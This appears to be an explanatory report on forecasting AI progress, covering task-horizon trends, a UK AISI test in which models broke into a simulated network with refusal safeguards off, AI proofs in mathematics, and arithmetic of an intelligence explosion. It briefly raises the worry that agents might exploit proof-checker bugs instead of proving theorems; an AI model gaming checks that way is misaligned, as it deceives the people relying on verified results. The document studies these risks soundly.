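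The jump may not be real, since several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. Developers also made other changes in the same few months, such as using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and the effects of these are hard to separate from those of reasoning. ryan_greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached just over two hours, and there was no very large jump that year. More recently, AI's contribution to AI research may have sped up progress, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

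Progress didn't accelerate on Epoch AI's fourth measure, which is based on a test called WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suspects that developers haven't trained models for these conditions, but it also had only a year of earlier data in which to look for a change. The three measures on which progress did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

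### The half-life model

A steady trend in the horizon can still produce an abrupt change for somebody who needs one particular job done. Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this in 2025. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of getting through then halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a radioactive substance. If it completes tasks of length *H* half the time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

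success rate = 2<sup>−*t*/*H*</sup>

An AI with a five-hour horizon has a 50% chance of getting through each five hours of work. A 40-hour task contains eight such intervals, so the AI succeeds once in 256 attempts, or 0.4% of the time. After three doublings, its horizon is 40 hours and it succeeds half the time. At the recent pace, three doublings take less than 11 months.

The half-life model simplifies METR's curve, which matters a lot here. Opus 4.6's first estimated horizons were 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate and about one hour at 80%. A half-life model with the same 50% horizon would give nearly five hours at 80%. The right-hand column of the table uses METR's formula with the slope that fits the two Opus 4.6 estimates (*b* is about 0.53).

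| 50% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task, half-life model | Success on a 40-hour task, METR's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.4% | 25% |
| 10 hours | 6% | 32% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 41% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 71% | 59% |
| 160 hours | 84% | 68% |

With METR's formula there is hardly any threshold, since success rises by only seven to nine percentage points with each doubling. Even a model with a five-hour horizon completes a quarter of the week-long tasks. The slope for one model is a noisy estimate, but it would have to be badly wrong for the columns to agree.

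They can partly be reconciled, though, because METR's curve averages results from very different tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If success comes abruptly on each task but at different times for different tasks, the average still rises gently. An employer with hundreds of varied tasks to automate would then see gradual progress, while somebody waiting for one specific task might see none for years and then a sudden change.

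### Many attempts, many workers

Computers can run many attempts in parallel, which can lower the threshold for success when a good result is easy to recognise. An AI that succeeds once in 256 tries has a 32% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and an even chance in 177. Under the half-life model, an AI with a ten-hour horizon needs only 11 attempts at a 40-hour task for an even chance. Repeated attempts help with a program that has to pass a set of tests, but much less with advice about whether to merge two companies, because nobody can tell which attempt is good.

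Cotra also raises the possibility that the length of tasks AI can complete could rise sharply once it passes a certain point. A one-hour job such as fixing a single bug is almost impossible to divide, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project that takes several person-years nearly always has separate parts. If long projects are collections of shorter ones, AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the parts.

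Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since even a well-documented project benefits when everyone understands the whole. Dividing a six-month project into parts that workers could do without that understanding might itself take two months. But AI is cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so the approach might work for a surprising number of software projects.

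### The institute's hardest network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

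AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours, according to the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

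The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such requests, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A company with staff watching its systems might have noticed and stopped them. However, these conditions are a weaker explanation for the difference between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol served as the control and made no progress.

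The half-life model with METR's doubling time doesn't predict such a sharp change. To have a 50% chance of 11 successes in a row, a model needs a horizon 11 times the length of the task. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts. A model with a 50% chance of failing all 12 has a horizon of about a quarter of the task's length. Growing from the shorter horizon to the longer one takes five and a half doublings, or roughly 20 months at the recent rate, but GPT-6 Astra came out only a few months after GPT-5.6 Sol. Either hacking ability grew much faster than METR's horizon, or GPT-5.6 Sol lacked a particular ability that the network required. The second explanation would fit GPT-5's pattern of always solving some tasks and never solving others.

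### Emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about similar jumps since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In arithmetic, for example, successively larger versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until one with 13 billion parameters did far better.

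Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a mark only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95%, 60%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. This is almost the same calculation as Ord's, with tokens in place of minutes.

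When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities had appeared under just two kinds of all-or-nothing marking. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in ordinary image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

Later work makes it hard to attribute every sudden improvement to the scoring. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, the models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, and then they improved. The same pattern appeared under smoother scoring. Anthropic researchers had also found in 2022 that, during training, small language models quite abruptly learn to continue a repeated pattern.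 That change shows up in how well they predict text, which is a smooth measure.

An ability that appears abruptly may still be predictable. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave smaller models extra training on a task and found that the ability then appeared at a smaller scale. They could sometimes use this to forecast when it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

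A jump can still matter even if it came from the scoring. Partial credit is reasonable for a sum with one wrong digit, but a program with one wrong token may not run at all, and a company cares whether an intruder got in. Partial scores are useful mainly as a warning. For Zero Energy, it would help to know how far GPT-5.6 Sol got in its failed attempts. If it often came close, partial scores could have given AISI early warning of the change, as they could have with GPT-3's arithmetic. If every attempt stopped at the same early obstacle, a missing ability is the more likely explanation.

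## Mathematics: superhuman results in one field

In 2020 even the largest version of GPT-3 could not reliably multiply two-digit numbers. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI has crossed the human range much faster in mathematics than it did in chess or Go, partly because a computer can check a proof.

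### From school medals to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school students six problems to solve in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They had no advantage in speed, because people first had to translate the problems into a formal language and the programs then took up to three days on some of them. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems and reached the gold-medal standard, working from the ordinary wording and within the students' time limit.

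AI took a first step into mathematical research by trying many variations and scoring each one automatically. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this approach to find a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this was the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem.

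In September OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. The proof covers what Genewein and colleagues call the "forced" version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

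People were close to a solution too. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on the problem for almost a year, with much help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on his and Alpöge's working sessions, and says he got no answer. In November the two announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

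### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had tried about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of those it tried. It claimed special cases of another 27%. Within four days it had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

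For 42% of the problems, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. These results are the most secure, provided the Lean version of each problem matches the original.

The release is better evidence of what AI can do alone than Navier–Stokes is, because most results came from one prompt to one AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The results were also cheap. The average one used as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. Including failed attempts, and assuming they cost the same, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000.

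One of the papers came close to the Riemann hypothesis, though it needed more than the standard procedure.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but they do so irregularly. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected their pattern to the zeta function, which begins as a simple sum:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is between 0 and 1. Riemann hypothesized that the real part is exactly 1/2 at all these zeros.

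OpenAI's October paper proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. It follows that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*<sup>7/8</sup>. The full hypothesis would lower this limit to roughly *x*<sup>1/2</sup>. For *x* = 10<sup>24</sup>, the first limit is about 10<sup>21</sup> and the second about 10<sup>12</sup>, a billion times smaller.

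Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released the full proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages a day, a mathematician would need 68 years to check them. Volunteers had verified the Lean version by 21 November.

### Two years from medallist to new theorems

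AI took 22 months to get from the Olympiad silver medal to the Erdős result, and 28 months to get to the Riemann hypothesis. In about two years, it went from the level of a strong student to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician who tried them. An Olympiad medallist is already far above the median person, but AI didn't take long to get through the lower part of the range either. Leech and colleagues recall that five years earlier all AI systems struggled with simple primary-school word problems. Chess programs took about half a century to improve by a comparable amount.

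Almost everyone expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved for longer. In August 2026, after an unreleased version of Claude proved a new result about prime numbers, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the announcement, forecasters expected a solution in 2035.

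A single problem is either open or solved, so solving one nine years earlier than forecast doesn't show that progress is nine years ahead of a trend. Epoch AI's mathematics index, which began rising faster when reasoning models appeared, gives a steadier picture because it averages many questions of different difficulty. A proof, however, fails if it has one serious gap, so models that improve gradually can go from proving no famous theorems to proving several within months.

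Still, the rise in autumn 2026 may have been steeper than the index shows. OpenAI described a "step change" in the performance of its internal model. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training that model only on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians. An index made up mostly of questions with known answers could easily miss part of such a change.

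### Why many attempts add up

In ordinary mathematics, somebody has to read a proof before anyone else can rely on it. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. If an AI produces a thousand attempts at a proof and one is right, people may never find it.

Lean removes most of this work. It reduces an argument to very small steps, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

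The advantage grows with the length of the proof. When Anthropic's agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, they proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Suppose that each had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody checked them. The chance that all were right would be

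0.999<sup>29,500</sup> ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup>

or about one in six and a half trillion. Now suppose that an agent gets each one right only half the time, but Lean rejects every failure and the agent tries again. It then needs two attempts per theorem on average, or 59,000 in total, and the finished proof has no wrong steps. Speed is very useful in the second case and nearly useless in the first.

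Researchers can also keep using the checked theorems in Lean's shared library indefinitely, and Lean becomes faster to use as more people contribute, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Researchers don't need to trust or even know whoever wrote a proof, which makes it much easier for thousands of copies of a model to build on one another's work.

But the checker can't verify that a Lean statement means what its author intended, and it could have bugs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers dealt with both risks for the Riemann hypothesis. They used a statement that experts had already vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

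Such care had become more important during 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own soundness (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). The volunteers used this checker on Alpöge's code.

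### What speed and numbers contributed

The September proof of Fermat's theorem took dozens of agents and one researcher 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents produced about six billion tokens, or 4.5 billion words, including 13 million lines of Lean. An advanced typist would need 71 years without a break to type that much. One copy of Fable 5.2, which writes 103 tokens a second, would need about 22 months. Serial speed therefore makes the writing nearly 40 times faster than the typist's, and running many copies in parallel makes it about 60 times faster again.

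This compares only writing speed, and people put far more thought into each word. A better comparison is with the project that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started in 2024 to produce the same computer-checked proof. He and his collaborators expected it to take several years.

The agents could work in parallel only because they could split up the job. A shared graph linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on, so any agent could see which pieces were ready to work on. Claude's earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project.

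Adding agents has diminishing returns. In November, 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2 reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with no researcher directing them. They were about nine times faster than the September team but wrote only a third as many tokens. Output per hour therefore rose only about threefold, though the team was at least ten times as large. Much of the gain probably came from a better model and from the 47 theorems the agents were given from the earlier proof.

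The same autumn, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of an even larger theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, finished the proof in 24 days. The human proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and nobody had fully understood it. Axiom found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

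In both cases the agents had a human proof to follow, but for Navier–Stokes they had to find a proof themselves. OpenAI used 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*. The solution came 88 hours after the first agents started, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. If all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours, they did as much work as a single agent would in a century, though they were spread over several problems.

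Speed mattered less for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge guided Claude for months. He found the analogy that the proof started from, while Claude did much of the technical work in areas he knew less well. Marcus (2026) believes that current AI could not have produced the proof alone (*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*). OpenAI's September effort gives this view some support, because its agents worked on every open Millennium problem, including the Riemann hypothesis, and the company announced a result only for Navier–Stokes.

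### Open problems and new theory

Several Millennium problems were still open in late November 2026, according to a Yam News report. One was P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Another was the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which concerns elliptic curves, given by equations such as *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> − 2. A curve with a higher rank has a richer supply of solutions in fractions. AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, Quanta Magazine reported, but they used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Fast searching can find a curve of higher rank without helping to answer the still-open question of whether ranks have a limit.

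Mathematicians also value problems for the theory that people develop to solve them. In March Tao said that part of the appeal of the Riemann hypothesis was that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" for it, or a new connection found between distant areas. Alpöge's proof may contain such ideas, but it is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling them will take years. Leech and colleagues note that the October paper on the zeta function describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This was enough to prove a result that, according to the number theorist Frank Calegari, nobody had imagined proving without the full Riemann hypothesis.

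Choosing which questions to ask is another skill, and OpenAI's release hardly tested it, because the problems were already open questions in the field. A model that can settle hundreds of them may or may not be good at posing new ones.

Strength in mathematics doesn't guarantee strength in neighbouring fields. Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra led other models in mathematics but not in software, although computers can check work in both. This is likely in part because software tests cover only selected cases, while a Lean proof covers every case of the theorem. Much software work also depends on what users want, which no automatic check can determine. OpenAI's training choices may also have contributed, because other companies' models did better at software.

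## AI research by AI: whether gradual progress speeds up

The main reason to expect gradual progress to turn abrupt somewhere near human level is that models that can write proofs and programs can also help build their successors. The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would surpass them at that too. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Good's claim that such a machine could "design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

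Good's argument gives no timetable. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a version that does, and it requires only faster machines, not cleverer ones. In simplified form, suppose that engineers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that AI programs as able as the engineers then take over the work. The programs' first doubling also takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. Within four years of the programs taking over, the number of doublings would grow without limit.

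Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth the percentage growth rate stays constant, while in hyperbolic growth it rises as the quantity grows, and mathematically the curve reaches infinity on a particular date. Real systems run into limits and level off long before that, but nobody knows where the limits are for AI research.

### Two meanings of a fast takeoff

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed instead calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

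An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year. The world economy grows by about 3% a year and needs about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be unlike anything in history. It could also be over in five years, with output quadrupling, if the one-year doubling came straight after the four-year one. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in the last of those years, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition but moderate by Bostrom's. The labels differ because Christiano looks at whether people would see a warning in the economy, while Bostrom looks at how long they would have to react once AI had reached human level.

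### The arithmetic of doublings

Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes a time *T*, and each later doubling takes *q* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

total time = *T* × (1 − *q*<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − *q*)

unless *q* is exactly 1, when they take *n* × *T*. If *q* is below 1, the total can never exceed *T* / (1 − *q*), however many doublings there are. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

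| Each doubling takes | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2 years |
| 10% less time | 6.5 years | 8.8 years | 10 years |
| The same time | 10 years | 20 years | No limit |
| 20% longer | 26 years | 187 years | No limit |

In the first row, the twentieth doubling takes one minute, which is hard to take literally. The second and fourth rows are more plausible and look similar at first. The first three doublings take 2.7 years in one and 3.6 in the other, a difference that noisy data could easily hide, but the totals for twenty doublings differ by a factor of more than 20.

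Two quantities determine *q*. If a doubling of ability makes research *s* times faster, and the next doubling needs *d* times as much research as the last, then

*q* = *d* / *s*

Solomonoff's simple case has *s* = 2 and *d* = 1, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If *s* were 1.5 and *d* were 1.8, each would take 20% longer. Progress speeds up only if AI raises the pace of research faster than the research gets harder (*s* > *d*).

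Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour. The extra labour raises the total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back. The effort then produces more capable AI. The first two stages together determine *s*, and the third determines *d*.

The past decade gives some evidence about *d*. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance. In all three, the computation needed halves every six to eight months. Genewein and colleagues report that this kind of progress has been steady for about a decade, during which the field took on far more people and money. If progress stayed steady while effort grew, each doubling of efficiency presumably takes more effort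 than the last. In that case *d* is above 1, and AI has to add a good deal of labour just to stop progress from slowing.

Better methods are also only part of progress. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better methods. The product is about 11. If AI made methods improve twice as fast and changed nothing else, the third factor would be 9 (3 × 3) and the product about 34. That is 5.1 doublings a year instead of 3.5, so overall progress would be about 45% faster.

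### What AI adds to researchers' work

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, calls the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. This has proved hard to measure. METR found that AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers about 20% slower. It started a larger study in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) write in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trust its results. More and more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those were probably the people it helped most. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

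A later pilot avoided the refusals by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a large difference between two models of the same year, but it comes from one task with an easily measured result. The hours also measure active human work, so a project that mostly waits for computers would gain less.

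One can also compare what people and AI agents achieve for the same money. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible, and by March 2026 the record was under 86 seconds. Interviews with two regular contributors suggest that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. In a test on the same problem, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make gains, but these disappeared when the experimenters repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains. They were better value than people on small budgets, but above a threshold of at most about $3,000, a person would have achieved more.

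At $2,500 for each 1%, a $3,000 budget buys an improvement of little more than 1%. Running the agent again would not produce the same gain a second time, probably because an agent is good at finding certain kinds of improvement, and a second copy looks for the ones the first has already found. If so, running many copies in parallel helps research less than one would expect from their number. However, the cost figures for humans are very rough, and stronger models have come out since. The test also left out people and agents working together, which is how the laboratories use agents.

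### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR used test results for released and unreleased models, records of computing and staff numbers, surveys, and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

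*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a central figure of 1.9, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. Other ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowers the central figure to 1.4. Readers also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

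The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that the cause may instead be reasoning training. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, perhaps because of the same kind of training. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to AI doing research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. If AI were speeding up its own development, one might expect progress in the leading models to have sped up twice by now, but each company's progress seems to have sped up only once.

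dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's published data and found that a jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. METR saw evidence that neither of these critics could see, and it does allow that other causes were more important in late 2025. Still, the public data can't settle what caused the change.

Davidson points out that if AI labour didn't produce the faster progress, then progress must have become easier to make, which also makes an explosion more likely because it lowers *d*. Davidson thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. An explosion requires each speed-up to cause another, and full automation might make progress two or three times faster without any further acceleration.

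### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published a longer record. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the best guide to progress is how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. The usual measure is the loss,

loss = average of −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

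OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on its own code that was not in their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computation and data, predict a slowdown.

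Small differences in loss seem to matter a great deal. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and at about 0.76 models began to produce one new mathematical result after another. Pachocki thinks another abrupt change might come between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and five and a half months at the new one.

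The bend in the line may have a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around the time of the bend as two years of research bearing fruit at once. If the company fixed its problems, applied the stored-up research and then used computing power it already had, the loss would drop steeply for a while without any help from AI. This seems quite likely to account for much of the change. If so, the rate will fall again once the backlog runs out, and the next year or so of data should help test this explanation.

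The sevenfold figure also exaggerates how much faster ability has grown. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. OpenAI's models were therefore improving considerably in the years when their loss hardly changed. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Kaplan (2026) lists this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as one drawback of using loss to set limits on AI.

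Pachocki nevertheless expects that AI may help produce a rapid surge of advances in training methods as early as 2027. OpenAI reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and that its programming agent contributed to insights about pretraining. Because the agents still fail at more than half of these tasks, people have to check their work. If that checking were no longer needed, the pace could rise sharply, as the speedup formula for partly automated jobs implies.

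### Training runs, experiments and chips

gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months each. Faster thinking can't shorten a run that already uses every available chip. If a company spends three months of every year on its main run, finishing the other nine months' work instantly would make the cycle at most four times faster. If the first doubling in Solomonoff's series takes a year, the fourth has to take six and a half weeks, which is less than the length of one such run.

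Chip production is slower still to expand, because a new factory takes years to build. The amount of computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. AI could design better chips, but factories would still have to make them. In the meantime, AI companies with more money can buy more chips, but only from what factories produce. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. Part of this acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which was growing fastest, became a larger share of the total.

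People who expect an explosion reply that researchers waste much of their computing on experiments that a better researcher would have skipped or run on a smaller model. The speedrun supports this. Its contestants invented Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights, on a training run that now takes less than two minutes, and much larger projects have since adopted it. Improvements in efficiency also reduce the computing needed for the next experiments. If methods become three times more efficient in a year, a run that took three months takes one, as long as the developers don't train a larger model instead.

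Not every discovery can be made so cheaply, though. Davidson mentions the possibility that much progress comes from methods that only work on very large models, and no number of two-minute runs would find those. On the other hand, Davidson thinks the evidence from Anthropic already rules out the strictest view, on which a shortage of computing cancels the benefit of extra labour. Research there sped up without faster growth in computing. The shortage could still start to matter later, when labour is ten times as plentiful and not just twice. (If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, even the strict view survives.)

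### A dilemma for fast takeoff

Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, tries to calculate how much better choices can achieve. In Luuk's model, a researcher picks ideas from a pool and tests them one at a time. Intelligence is a number *β* between 0 and 1. With probability *β* the researcher picks the best available idea, and otherwise picks at random. If a share *r* of the ideas in the pool are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is

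*β* + (1 − *β*) × *r*

If half of all ideas are useful, a superintelligent researcher with *β* = 0.9 makes progress 1.7 times as fast as an ordinary one with *β* = 0.1. If one in ten is useful, it makes progress 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas become very rare, the advantage approaches a maximum of nine times, the ratio of the two values of *β*.

Intelligence hardly helps a researcher when most ideas are good, because almost any choice will do. It helps a lot when most ideas are bad, but the good ones still need testing, and each test takes as long as before. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as on a computer. A researcher with a large advantage over people may therefore still make slow progress in calendar time. Requiring slow approval for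 some steps on a computer had a similar effect, cutting the superintelligent researcher's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8.

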